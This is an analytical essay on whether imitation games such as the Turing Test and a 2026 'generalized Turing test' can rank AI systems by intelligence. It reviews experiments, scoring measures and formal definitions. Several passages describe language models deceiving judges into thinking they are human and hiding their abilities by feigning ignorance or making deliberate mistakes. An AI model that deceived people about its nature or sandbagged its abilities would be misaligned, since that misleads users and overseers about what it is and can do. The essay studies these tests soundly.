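# Can the Turing Test be extended to show that one AI system is strictly more intelligent than another, or than humans?

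## The imitation game and three meanings of "more intelligent"

The Turing Test assesses whether a machine can think by having a human judge hold a typed conversation and try to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) because he found the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The test compares one machine with people and usually gives a pass or a fail, so two machines with the same result may still differ a great deal. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to compare arbitrary agents with one another, where an agent is anything that exchanges messages in turns, whether a person, a language model or a simple program. Whether such an imitation game can show that one agent is more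 intelligent than another depends on what "more intelligent" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings, which can give different answers.

### Turing's game

Turing started from a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, hidden from view and known only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, though the man can type anything she can. Ideally the players communicate by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal who is who. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the more familiar version, in which the machine plays against a person of either sex and the interrogator must say which is the machine.

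The interrogator may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The hidden player takes half a minute to add the numbers and is wrong by a hundred. Gonçalves (2024) points out in *Passed the Turing Test* that Turing wanted an interrogator with no expert knowledge of machines, which makes the machine's task somewhat easier.

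Turing set neither a time limit nor a number of games, and researchers have scored the game in different ways. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) uses Turing's original standard, which compares the interrogator's success against the machine with the interrogator's success when a man imitates a woman. Most modern experiments use a simpler standard, under which the machine passes if interrogators cannot pick out the human more reliably than chance. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that the language model GPT-4.5 passed by this simpler standard, with interrogators taking it for the human 73% of the time.

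Some people have instead used a forecast of Turing's as the pass mark. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would identify the machine correctly at most 70 percent of the time. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 percent of the judges in a competition, and it was reported to have passed the test on the basis of this forecast. Temtsin and colleagues call this use of the forecast a misinterpretation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable settings of the test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing said in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test, which suggests that 70 percent after five minutes was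 not his standard.

### Which of two models is more intelligent?

In his March 30 blog post *What is Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Dan Mitropolsky (2026) listed three questions that he thought had no good answer: how anyone will know when "artificial general intelligence" has arrived, how to tell which of two AI models is more intelligent, and whether there is a closed loop in which models could improve themselves without outside supervision. He suggested that a wider version of Turing's game could help with all three. For self-improvement, he hoped that if ranking higher means being able to pass for the earlier models and do a bit more, each new model would have to keep its predecessors' abilities and add to them.

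Three invented agents, P, Q and R, help to separate what "more intelligent" might mean here. Each takes three tests, marked out of 100.

| Agent | Algebra | Translation | Route planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 75 | 30 | 65 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| R | 50 | 45 | 25 | 40 |

Under the strictest meaning, A is more intelligent than B if A does at least as well as B on every task and better on at least one. By that standard, P and Q are both more intelligent than R, but P and Q can't be ranked against each other because P wins at algebra and translation and loses at route planning. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) cites a related definition by Bringsjord and Schimanski, under which an agent is intelligent exactly when it does very well on every established and validated test of human intelligence. Once each of two agents has beaten the other at some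 task, no further test can rank them, so comparisons over a long list of tasks will often be inconclusive.

"More intelligent" can also mean having a higher average score over a chosen set of tasks. By this measure, P beats Q, 65 to 60. An average can rank any two agents or show a tie, but someone has to choose the weights. If route planning counts twice, P falls to (90 + 75 + 30 + 30)/4 = 56.25, while Q stays at 60 and takes the lead. R doesn't rise above P or Q under any positive weights. An agent that is superior task by task has the higher average under any such weights, but a higher average guarantees only that the agent is better on at least one task.

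Legg and Hutter's own measure, "universal intelligence", is a weighted total of this kind over every environment that a computer could simulate. The weight of an environment is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so each extra bit halves the weight. They justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Most benchmark designers can't justify their weights as well, but the weighting is still a choice. Also, no algorithm can compute K in general.

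The difference between these two meanings matters for a system that tries to improve itself. Suppose it moves from Q's scores to P's, so that its average rises by five points but its route planning score drops by half. That is progress if judged by the average, but not if progress requires superiority on every task.

Mitropolsky's proposal, which uses neither, counts A as more intelligent than B if A can pass for B but B cannot pass for A. It needs no list of tasks, since the questioning agent chooses what to ask. It assumes that an agent that can pass for B can do whatever B can do, at least as far as B can check. Turing had already noticed that imitation can fail in one direction. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would make "a very poor showing", because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

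Under generous assumptions, one-way imitation matches task-by-task superiority. Suppose test scores are the only clue to an agent's identity, all three agents know one another's scores, and each can deliberately do worse than its best. Then P can pass for R by holding back, but R cannot pass for P. Neither P nor Q can pass for the other, because Q cannot reach 90 in algebra and P cannot reach 60 in route planning. But real agents also have habits of phrasing, and they may never have met the agent they are supposed to imitate. An agent that could solve every problem R solves, and harder ones too, would still fail to pass for R if it could not imitate R's writing style.

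Another problem also comes from Turing's paper, which describes an imitation game in which the imitated party is a machine. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, and that the interrogator would be unable to tell them apart. The computer would need a new program for each machine. If "A can pass for B" meant that A's hardware could do so under some program, every sufficiently large and fast computer would tie with every other. Mitropolsky writes that A's hardware must be at least as powerful as B's if A can produce the same output. Even if that is true, it does little to rank modern systems. The comparison therefore has to be between agents running their existing programs.

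### The vocabulary of orders

Each of these meanings rests on a relation of the form "A ranks at least as high as B". In standard mathematical terms, A is *strictly above* B when A ranks at least as high as B but B does not rank at least as high as A. This is what Mitropolsky means by "strictly more intelligent". A and B tie if each ranks at least as high as the other, and they are *incomparable* if neither does. Judged task by task, P and Q are incomparable rather than tied, because one leads by 30 points in algebra and the other leads by 30 points in route planning.

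A comparison is *transitive* if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. Comparing averages is transitive, and so is comparing lists of scores task by task. Contests might not be, since Anna could usually beat Ben at chess, Ben usually beat Carl, and Carl usually beat Anna.

A *partial order* is a transitive comparison that may leave some pairs incomparable. A *total order* has no incomparable pairs, so it ranks everything in a single line. (Strictly, both definitions treat tied agents as one item and require every agent to rank at least as high as itself.) Comparing the agents in the table task by task gives a partial order in which P and Q both rank above R, but neither ranks above the other. Ranking them by average gives a total order of P, then Q, then R.

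Mitropolsky wrote in March that any two agents are comparable, so a transitive imitation test would sort all agents into layers. His definition does not support this. Suppose a chess program that cannot translate and a translation program that cannot play chess question each other, each asking about the task it can do. Neither can pass for the other, so neither ranks at least as high as the other. In their fuller paper in May, Mitropolsky and colleagues describe only a partial ordering, and only if the comparison is transitive.

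### Indistinguishability and distinguishing advantage

For A to pass for B, someone has to be unable to tell them apart, and cryptographers have made that idea precise. Their standard example is a program that stretches a short random string into a long one. The output is not truly random, because the short string determines all of it, but they count it as good as random if no feasible test can distinguish it from a truly random string.

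Goldreich (2000), in *Pseudorandomness*, uses a coin toss to show that how random an event is depends on what the observer can measure and compute. Alice tosses a coin and Bob has to call it while it is in the air. The coin's motion already determines the outcome in principle, but Bob is right only half the time because he cannot measure the motion and work out the result before the coin lands. With good instruments and a fast enough computer, he might do much better.

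The formal definition concerns two sources of strings, X and Y, with a number n that sets how long the strings are. A test D reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test D and every positive polynomial q,

|Pr[D outputs 1 on X] − Pr[D outputs 1 on Y]| < 1/q(n)

once n is large enough. "Efficient" means that the running time of D grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gap between D's behavior on X and on Y must therefore shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. Wigderson, in *Imitation Games*, puts Turing's test into the same mold: a referee faces either a human or a robot, and the robot counts as intelligent if every human referee makes much the same guess in both cases.

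An imitation game between two agents needs only a simpler measure. One agent, the *imitator*, pretends to be the other, the *target*. The agent that asks the questions and judges which of them it is facing is the *distinguisher*. It is equally likely to face either one, so guessing is right half the time. Its *distinguishing advantage* is d = p − 1/2, where p is the fraction of its verdicts that are correct.

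Suppose a distinguisher plays 100 games against the target and 100 against the imitator. It identifies the target correctly 70 times and the imitator 54 times. It is right 124 times out of 200, so its success rate is p = 0.62 and its advantage is d = 0.12. Luck is unlikely to explain this, since random guessing would give between 86 and 114 right answers in about 95 of every 100 such series. An advantage of 0 means the distinguisher did no better than guessing, and 0.5 means it was never wrong. Turing's 70 percent corresponds to an advantage of 0.20.

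Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, also use a different measure, the difference between how often the distinguisher gives a particular verdict in the two situations. In the example, it answers "target" in 70% of the games against the target and 46% of the games against the imitator, a difference of 0.24, which is exactly twice d. Boneh and Shoup also take the absolute value, which can change the conclusion. Interrogators who take a machine for the human 73% of the time are right 27% of the time, so d = −0.23. A cryptographer would say that they can tell the two apart very well, because reversing their answers would make them right 73% of the time. Mitropolsky and colleagues keep the minus sign, so the imitation succeeds by their definition.

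The larger difference is how many tests the imitator has to pass. Cryptographic indistinguishability must hold against every efficient test, so a programmer can safely use pseudorandom numbers in place of random ones in any efficient task. If the results were noticeably different, the task itself would be a test that told them apart. An agent that passes for B in front of a single distinguisher has no such guarantee. Its success depends on which questions that distinguisher thought to ask and how well the distinguisher could mark the answers. If R, with its 50 in algebra, asked the questions, it might be unable to see that one set of answers deserved 90 and another 60.

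## Why a test with human judges cannot rank systems above human level

A machine succeeds in Turing's game by answering as a person would, whether or not the answer is right. Abilities that people lack don't help it, and showing them would reveal that it is a machine. Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by setting it sums, because it would never get one wrong. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". His sample questions and answers include a wrong sum, which is the kind of answer such a machine would have to give.

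The judge's own knowledge also limits the test, just as R could not mark algebra beyond its own level. Judges can't tell the proof of a hard theorem from plausible nonsense if they can't follow it. Even if they can, they may well decide that a machine wrote it, because so few people could have.

Suppose one machine is slightly better than people at mathematics and another is far better. To pass, both must answer mathematical questions at a human level, and if they do so equally well, judges can't tell from the answers which machine is better. A pass therefore shows at most that a system can reach human level in conversation. The test can still separate weak programs from human-level ones, because a program that can't follow a conversation will fail, but it gives the same result for every system above human level that hides its extra ability well enough.

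In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) puts the Turing Test in a category he calls "Ceiling", for tasks where human performance is the goal and nothing can exceed it. Making realistic human voices is another of his examples.

### Why a 73% win rate is not superhuman intelligence

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its games. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4.5 might seem to have exceeded this ceiling. Each judge typed messages to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes said which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. They took turns as judge and as human player, and the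 analysis covers 1,023 games.

Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A basic prompt told the models to convince the judge that they were human and gave them some background, such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

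| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

These percentages are a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under either prompt, yet the persona doubled its win rate. LLaMa with the persona won more than half of its games against the human players with one group of judges, but slightly less than half with the other. GPT-4o did no better than a program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions.

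The judges mostly did not test ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned the player's writing style. When judges based a verdict on knowledge, they took ignorance as a sign that the player was human, and "they lacked knowledge" was among the reasons that most often went with a correct verdict. Jones and Bergen remark that modern models have to feign ignorance of things most people don't know, which is a broader form of Turing's deliberate mistake. Newswav reported that the researchers thought the persona worked partly because it led the models to make mistakes as a person would.

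Jones and Bergen explain GPT-4.5's 73% score by saying that judges compare each player with their own idea of how humans and machines behave. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a human better than a real person does. Some judges even took ELIZA for the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The human players also had no persona to work from, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. They reject the charge that the models won by mere tricks, arguing that a machine can't reach 50% without seeming more human than about half the people it is compared with. This is a fair defense of the claim that the models are humanlike, but it gives no reason to think that a model at 73% is more intelligent than the people it beat.

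A longer version of the experiment shows the ceiling more directly. Jones and Bergen ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 Prolific participants, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5 is newer and much stronger than LLaMa, but with only about 150 games each, the three-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

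More systems keep reaching the same level. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model also passed in Finnish, although the experimenters had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that the judges had a modest ability to spot the machine. But even a much larger trial with the same outcome would not show whether this model was better or worse than GPT-5.

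### Different judges, different rankings

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a Harvard-led team (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues) ran a far larger set of tests. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, 36,499 in total, on six tasks: captioning images, associating words, holding a conversation, naming the main color of an image, listing the objects in it, and predicting where people would look. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then judged whether answers came from a person or a machine.

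Human judges did only a little better than guessing. They were right 57% of the time on captions, 53% on word associations and 57% on conversations (distinguishing advantages of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.07). But these judges read finished answers and could not ask questions. When the team let judges question GPT-3.5 and a person live through a phone app, they identified the machine every time. The model sometimes announced that it was an AI while refusing a question. It could also talk easily about technical points in chemistry and physics that stump most people, so here too, having more ability than the target was a clue. Judges made some mistakes when the team repeated the live test using LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off.

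Some of the AI judges were simple classifiers trained on answers labeled "human" or "machine". On captions, one of them recognized 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine answers without seeing the images, while human judges recognized 67% and 46%. Much of this advantage came from having more training examples. In a separate experiment, people were given examples with feedback, and they did better on captions than the classifier did when it was trained on no more examples than they had received.

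The results for a chatbot called Blenderbot are a problem for ranking systems this way. Human judges took its side of conversations between AIs for human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for people talking to each other. They also found it slightly harder to detect than GPT-3.5, a more capable model. Yet Blenderbot was the easiest of all the models for the classifier to detect. It therefore ranked first with human judges and last with the classifier, and neither ranking matched the models' ability. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in captioning, where a model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP imitated people better.

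Hernández-Orallo notes that an imitator may fool a judge because the imitator is good, because the judge is bad, or both. He recommends machine judges that learn as they go, because human judges eventually stop improving. A better judge would catch more imitators, but as long as the target is human, it would still be looking for departures from human behavior, which include brilliant answers as well as stupid ones.

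### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Philosophers had attacked the test as a measure of intelligence long before any machine passed it. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), Robert French argued that passing is not necessary for intelligence. He imagined islanders who have only seen seagulls fly, and who decide that a thing can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull. Helicopters and bats fail the islanders' test. French thought an intelligent machine that had not lived a human life would likewise fail Turing's test, because a judge could ask questions whose answers depend on countless small human experiences. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that imitating people was the wrong goal for AI research.

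Turing anticipated part of this problem. He considered the objection that machines might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what people do, and called it "a very strong one". He answered that if a machine can play the game well anyway, the objection need not trouble us. That is reasonable if the only aim is to show that some machine can think. But ranking machines also requires interpreting their failures, and a machine may fail because it is too weak, because it can't hide how strong it is, or because it writes strangely.

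The other objection is that a system can pass without being intelligent. Judges can be gullible, as ELIZA's 23% suggests, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, replies that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. He compares the judge's verdict to the result of a televised cooking contest, which depends on the judges' tastes as well as the food. He also argues that there are many Turing-like tests rather than a single Turing Test, and he thinks it better to ask whether a system has consistently passed many of them before many judges.

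Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, such as ordinary users having a friendly chat, from "incredulous" ones, such as experts who probe for missing abilities. His incredulous judge wants to see a system make its own plans, revise its beliefs for good reasons and remember what it has learned. Rapaport thinks language models have passed with credulous judges but generally not with incredulous ones.

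This is a good reply to the objection that passing the test proves nothing about what happens inside the machine, because Rapaport doesn't claim that it does. It is less useful for ranking systems. If a system's intelligence depends on who is judging it, two judges can rank the same systems differently and both be right. Tougher judges raise the standard, but the standard Rapaport gives them is an ideally intelligent human, and a machine that surpassed that standard could still only pass.

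### Three attempts to lift the ceiling

The simplest change is to ask judges which answer they prefer instead of which one is human. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser proposed this in 2024 as the Strong Turing Test. A machine then doesn't have to hide its abilities to do well, and if it wins well over half the time against people, the judges liked its answers better. Judges can also compare two machines directly, as they do on public preference leaderboards.

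How far such a test can rank systems depends on how hard the answers are to check. Hernández-Orallo separates the effort of solving a problem from the effort of verifying a solution. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and anyone can see whether a robot has got out of a maze. On tasks like these, human judges can rank systems well beyond human level. It is much harder to judge a translation of a poem, or whether a route is the best possible. Suppose two systems answer 100 questions and the judge can check only 80 of them. If both systems get those 80 right, but one gets 15 of the other 20 right and the other gets 5, the judge sees no difference in accuracy and has to choose by style or confidence.

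*The Turing Ratio* (2003) replaces imitation with task performance, comparing people and algorithms "up to and beyond human performance levels". It also proposes weighting tasks by how common and important they are, so that a system needs to be good at many things to score well. In the basic version, the ratio is the system's score divided by a human score. Hernández-Orallo calculates it for a Pac-Man program that scored 999,990 points, where the best human score was about 266,330 and the average about 15,693. The ratio is nearly 4 against the best player and about 64 against the average one. He considers such figures meaningless because a game's designers can award points however they like. The program may well be better than any person at Pac-Man, but it isn't four or 64 times better in any sense that carries over to another task.

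When two machines' scores are divided by a human score, the choice of human score cannot change their order on a single task, but it can reverse their order when the ratios are averaged over several tasks. Suppose machine A scores 400 in one game and 20 in another, while machine B scores 200 and 30. If average players score 100 and 10, A's ratios are 4 and 2 and B's are 2 and 3, so A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If the best players, who score 500 and 20, are used instead, B has the higher mean, 0.95 against 0.9. The tasks also have maximum scores. The Pac-Man program had reached the maximum, so an even better player could only tie with it.

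The third proposal, *The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2017), keeps the imitation but has humans and machines all judge one another. A machine passes if the humans consistently mistake it for a human and it can reliably identify the machines that the humans also recognize as machines. Walsh wanted to stop chatbots from getting by on deception alone, such as changing the subject whenever a question is hard. He also suggests conversations of about 30 minutes, with at least a dozen humans and a dozen machines.

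The Meta-Turing Test can therefore separate a machine that only imitates from one that can also detect, but people set the standard for both skills. Walsh does not require a machine to spot other machines that fool humans. If he did, a machine could fail only because another contestant was replaced with a better imitator. The rule is sensible, but it gives a machine no credit for detecting what people miss, as the caption classifier did. Walsh also suggests that there is an argument for never running the test again once a machine has passed, because nobody could then claim to tell humans and machines apart reliably. If two machines passed in that final round, there would be no later round to separate them.

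## The generalized Turing test and its definition of "strictly more intelligent"

All three proposals use people as judges or as the standard of comparison. *The Generalized Turing Test* (Mitropolsky, Hong and colleagues, May 2026) does not require people. Any agent can be the target, and a copy of the target acts as the distinguisher. A machine that is brilliant at mathematics then has to hide its ability only when it imitates something worse at mathematics.

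### How a game works

Each game tests whether one agent, A, can pass for another, B.

1. A copy of B becomes the distinguisher. Its instructions say that it will talk to an unknown agent and must work out whether that agent is another B.
2. A fair coin decides whether the unknown agent is a second copy of B or A.
3. The distinguisher writes the first message. If the coin chose B, the second copy sees only this message. If the coin chose A, A also sees instructions to imitate B and to convince the distinguisher that it is talking to another B.
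4. The two exchange messages until the distinguisher gives its verdict, 1 for "same" or 0 for "different". It is right if it answers 1 to its own copy or 0 to A.

A copy of a language model is a separate conversation with the same model, so the distinguisher and the second copy share no memory of the game and can't agree on a secret signal. In his March blog post, Mitropolsky writes about agent "types", so "human" can be a type and different people can be its copies.

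The second copy of B plays a more passive part than the woman in Turing's original game, who knows that she is playing and tries to help the interrogator. A knows the full setup, but the second copy of B has no instructions, so it doesn't know that it should prove its identity unless the distinguisher's questions make that clear.

In the March post, the distinguisher is told which agent A is and that the odds are even. In the later experiments, it is told neither and is only instructed to find out whether the other agent is the same model as itself. This difference could change the result, because a distinguisher that knows which agent A is can probe A's weak points, and one that doesn't know the odds may assume that impostors are rare.

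### From verdicts to "strictly above"

Let q be the fraction of games against its own copy in which B answers "same", and f the fraction of games against A in which B answers "same". Since the coin is fair, B's overall rate of correct verdicts is

p(A,B) = ½q + ½(1 − f)

and its distinguishing advantage is

d(A,B) = p(A,B) − ½ = ½(q − f).

The first letter always stands for the imitator, and the second for the agent that is both target and distinguisher.

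Under the *Turing comparator*, written ≥, A ≥ B holds if d(A,B) is no more than a chosen tolerance, ε. As before, A is "strictly more intelligent" than B if A ≥ B holds and B ≥ A does not.

In an invented example with a tolerance of 0.05, A first imitates B. B accepts its own copy in 80% of games and accepts A in 74%, so p(A,B) = 0.40 + 0.13 = 0.53 and d(A,B) = 0.03. This is within the tolerance, so A ≥ B. Then B imitates A while a copy of A asks the questions. A accepts its own copy in 90% of games but accepts B in only 30%, so p(B,A) = 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 and d(B,A) = 0.30. This exceeds the tolerance, so B fails and A is strictly above B.

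The two directions are separate experiments, and neither result determines the other. Every pair therefore falls into one of four classes.

| Does A pass for B? | Does B pass for A? | Outcome | Example of d(A,B) and d(B,A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A strictly above B | 0.03 and 0.30 |
| No | Yes | B strictly above A | 0.22 and 0.01 |
| Yes | Yes | Tie | 0.04 and 0.02 |
| No | No | Incomparable | 0.35 and 0.41 |

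The choice of tolerance, ε, can change how a pair is classified. In the worked example, A and B are incomparable if ε is below 0.03, A is strictly above B if ε is at least 0.03 but less than 0.30, and they tie if ε is 0.30 or more. Every pair ties at ε = 0.5 because no advantage can exceed 0.5. Mitropolsky wrote in March that he did not know the right value and that it might depend on the length of the conversation. Small tolerances also require many games. If B plays n games against its copy and n against A, the standard error of d (its typical error due to chance) can be as large as 0.35/√n. Reducing it to 0.01 could take 1,250 games of each kind.

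A low advantage doesn't always mean a good imitation. A program that answers "same" to everybody has q = f = 1, so d = 0 and every agent passes for it, even one that replies with blank messages. The same happens if B is able but can't recognize its own copies. The comparator uses only the difference between q and f, so readers need both numbers to interpret a result.

Turing's test is one half of such a comparison. If B is "human", people judge whether machine A can pass for a person, and passing means that A ≥ human. In the other half, people try to pass for the machine while a copy of it questions them. The machine is strictly more intelligent than humans if it passes and they fail. The second half lets the test show intelligence above the human level, since the machine can ask for things that no person can do.

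The machine may also win rather easily. If GPT-4.5 repeated its 73% win rate in a generalized Turing test, the human players would then have to pass for GPT-4.5, and a request for a page on an obscure subject would probably expose most of them. GPT-4.5 would then count as strictly more intelligent than they are, even though it had passed for human largely by using slang and small talk.

### Why the target is also the judge

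The definition has to name a judge, since an imitation may fool one observer but not another. A human judge would bring back the problem of answers that people can't check. If B is both the target and the judge, a more capable target is usually also a more capable judge, and nobody has to choose an outside authority. B can also compare each reply with what it would have said itself.

Two awkward cases remain. A might fool B but no other observer, for example by exploiting a blind spot of B's. Or B might catch A when people find the imitation completely convincing. Mitropolsky and colleagues count the second case in the test's favor, because it would mean the test still works when models exceed their human observers. That is fair if B has noticed a real difference in ability, but B may have noticed only a difference in phrasing.

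Another problem is that the result mixes A's skill as an imitator with B's skill as an interrogator. If a software update made B better at asking questions but didn't change its answers, B would become harder to rank above. A could go from passing to failing even though it hadn't changed and had nothing new to imitate.

### Imitation that no questioning could expose

A stricter definition would require that no possible questioning could reveal a difference between A's imitation and B. This is *statistical imitation*, and it needs no particular judge. Let y be everything said in the conversation so far and x a possible next message. B sends x with probability B(x|y), and A, while imitating B, sends it with probability A(x|y). The gap between them at that point is

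Σ |A(x|y) − B(x|y)|,

added up over all possible messages x. Statistical imitation requires the average gap to be at most ε for every possible way of choosing the conversation y. One way is to pick the same conversation every time, so the gap has to be that small after every single conversation, however strange.

Suppose the distinguisher asks for a color, and B says "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, while A says each half the time. The gap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. After hearing one answer, the best possible judge will be right 55% of the time, by guessing "B" after "red" and "A" after "blue". A judge who counted the reds in 100 independent answers would be right about 84% of the time. A small permitted gap can therefore add up over a long conversation, and only a gap of zero rules out detection.

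Nobody can test for statistical imitation by playing games. A could match B everywhere except after one 20-character string, and an ordinary keyboard can produce about 4 × 10^39 strings of that length, so any sample of conversations would probably miss it. The definition is still useful in proofs because the gaps between successive agents in a chain add up predictably.

Chutchev (2010), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, had already studied the difference between satisfying every questioner and satisfying one. In his test, an interrogator puts the same questions to a target and an imitator and must say which one is on the left. The participants are mostly ordinary deterministic programs. He calls two machines "similar" if they give the same answers to every possible sequence of questions, which is statistical imitation with no tolerance.

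Chutchev proves that, for any such interrogator and target, some machine can pass while ignoring the questions. The interrogator and the target both follow fixed rules, so their conversation is determined in advance, and the imitator needs only a list of the target's lines. The interrogator then sees identical answers from both sides, so it can't be right both before and after the two swap places. Such an imitator is generally nothing like the target, and one unexpected question would expose it. Language models usually vary their questions from game to game, so a fixed list would not fool them for long, but the result shows that passing with a single judge can guarantee very little.

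He also proves that no general procedure can write these lists. If there were one, it could produce an imitator for every possible target. Someone could then build a target whose first answer differs from the first imitator's first answer, whose second differs from the second imitator's second, and so on. This target is itself a program, so the procedure should have produced an imitator for it, but the target differs from every imitator the procedure produces. In a stricter form of the test, a machine also fails if it doesn't answer a question. Chutchev shows that, for this form, no general procedure can construct a successful imitator of any kind.

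In his last result, the target answers by tossing a coin. An interrogator with no limit on computing time can search all possible programs for one that reproduces the answers so far. It eventually finds a match if the answers come from the imitator, but a match with real coin tosses is very unlikely. With suitable settings, it mistakes the coin for a program less than once in 500,000 tests. Cryptographers' pseudorandom generators would fail this test, although they fool every judge with realistic computing power. If "more intelligent" required statistical imitation, no deterministic program could count as more intelligent than a coin.

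### Interviewing the target first

A may fail the ordinary test simply because it has no information about B. For example, a model released in January can't have been trained on text about a model released in June. In the version with *querying*, A first interviews one copy of B and then plays the usual game against a fresh copy. A has access to the interview during the game, but the distinguisher doesn't.

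In the extreme case, B is a small program that contains a long random password and gives it to anyone who asks. As distinguisher, B asks for the password and answers "same" only if the reply is correct. B's copy always gives the correct password, while A has practically no chance of guessing it, so q = 1, f = 0 and d = 0.5. If A can interview a specimen first, it can ask for the password and repeat it in the game. Then f = 1 and d = 0, even though A's ability to reason has not changed.

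An interview wouldn't help against a slightly more careful program. B could send a new random number each time and accept only a reply calculated from that number with a secret key, rather than a fixed password. If the calculation was a good cipher, A could collect a thousand correct replies from the specimen and still be unable to answer the next number. No agent without the key, however intelligent, could then rank above this program. The program also couldn't pass for an agent that can hold a conversation, so it would be incomparable with any such agent without the key.

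Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that an agent A able to pass without an interview can also pass with one, assuming the interview rarely changes how A behaves. If A passes the ordinary test with tolerance ε₁, and the interview changes its behavior in a fraction ε₂ of games, then A passes the test with an interview at tolerance ε₁ + ½ε₂. The factor of ½ is there because, at worst, B catches A in every game where the interview changes A's behavior, but A is the unknown agent only half the time. If ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.10, the new tolerance is 0.08. The assumption does not hold for some of the models they tested.

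The March post also has a version in which the distinguisher can consult another copy of itself during the game. B could then ask this copy the same questions and compare its replies with the unknown agent's.

### Outside judges and limited turns

In the basic test, B is both the agent being imitated and the judge. The *universal* version instead uses a third agent, D, to judge whether it is talking to B or to A imitating B. Relative to D, A ≥ B if D's advantage is within the tolerance. A separate judge would reveal an imitator that fools only its target, and could compare many pairs by the same standard. But D may know very little about B, so the paper describes a further variant in which D interviews B before judging.

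The outcome now depends on the choice of D, and two extreme choices give no ranking. If D is too weak to notice any differences, every agent passes for every other and they all tie. If D is strong enough to catch every imitator, no agent passes for any other and they are all incomparable. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest that the ability to tell other agents apart, and so avoid the first outcome, could itself be a measure of intelligence.

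The bounded versions limit the number of turns. One limits A's interview to n exchanges and measures how fast B's advantage shrinks as n grows. In the strictest form, it must shrink as fast as cryptographers require. An advantage of 0.5/2ⁿ (about 0.0005 after ten exchanges) would meet that standard, but one of 0.5/n (0.05 after ten) would not. A can get around the limit by packing many questions into a single message, so the paper suggests limiting message length as well.

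Another bounded version limits the distinguisher to n turns with the unknown agent. More turns should help the distinguisher, so the tolerance rises with n. A tolerance of 0.05n reaches 0.5 after ten turns and excludes no imitator from then on. A tolerance such as 0.5 − 1/(n + 2) is more informative because it stays below 0.5 however long the conversation lasts, which means the distinguisher never becomes certain. A rising tolerance describes a good imitation more realistically than a single tolerance for conversations of every length, since almost any imitator will eventually make a mistake.

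### How the claims changed

The proposal became more modest during 2026. In March, Mitropolsky called this "perhaps the only definition of (relative) intelligence that one can come up with". The May paper, subtitled "A Foundation for Comparing Intelligence", presented the comparator as a measure of relative intelligence independent of any particular task or dataset. The revised version is titled *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, and its summary suggests only that indistinguishability could be a useful signal for comparing agents. It adds that agreement with other rankings does not prove that the test measures general intelligence.

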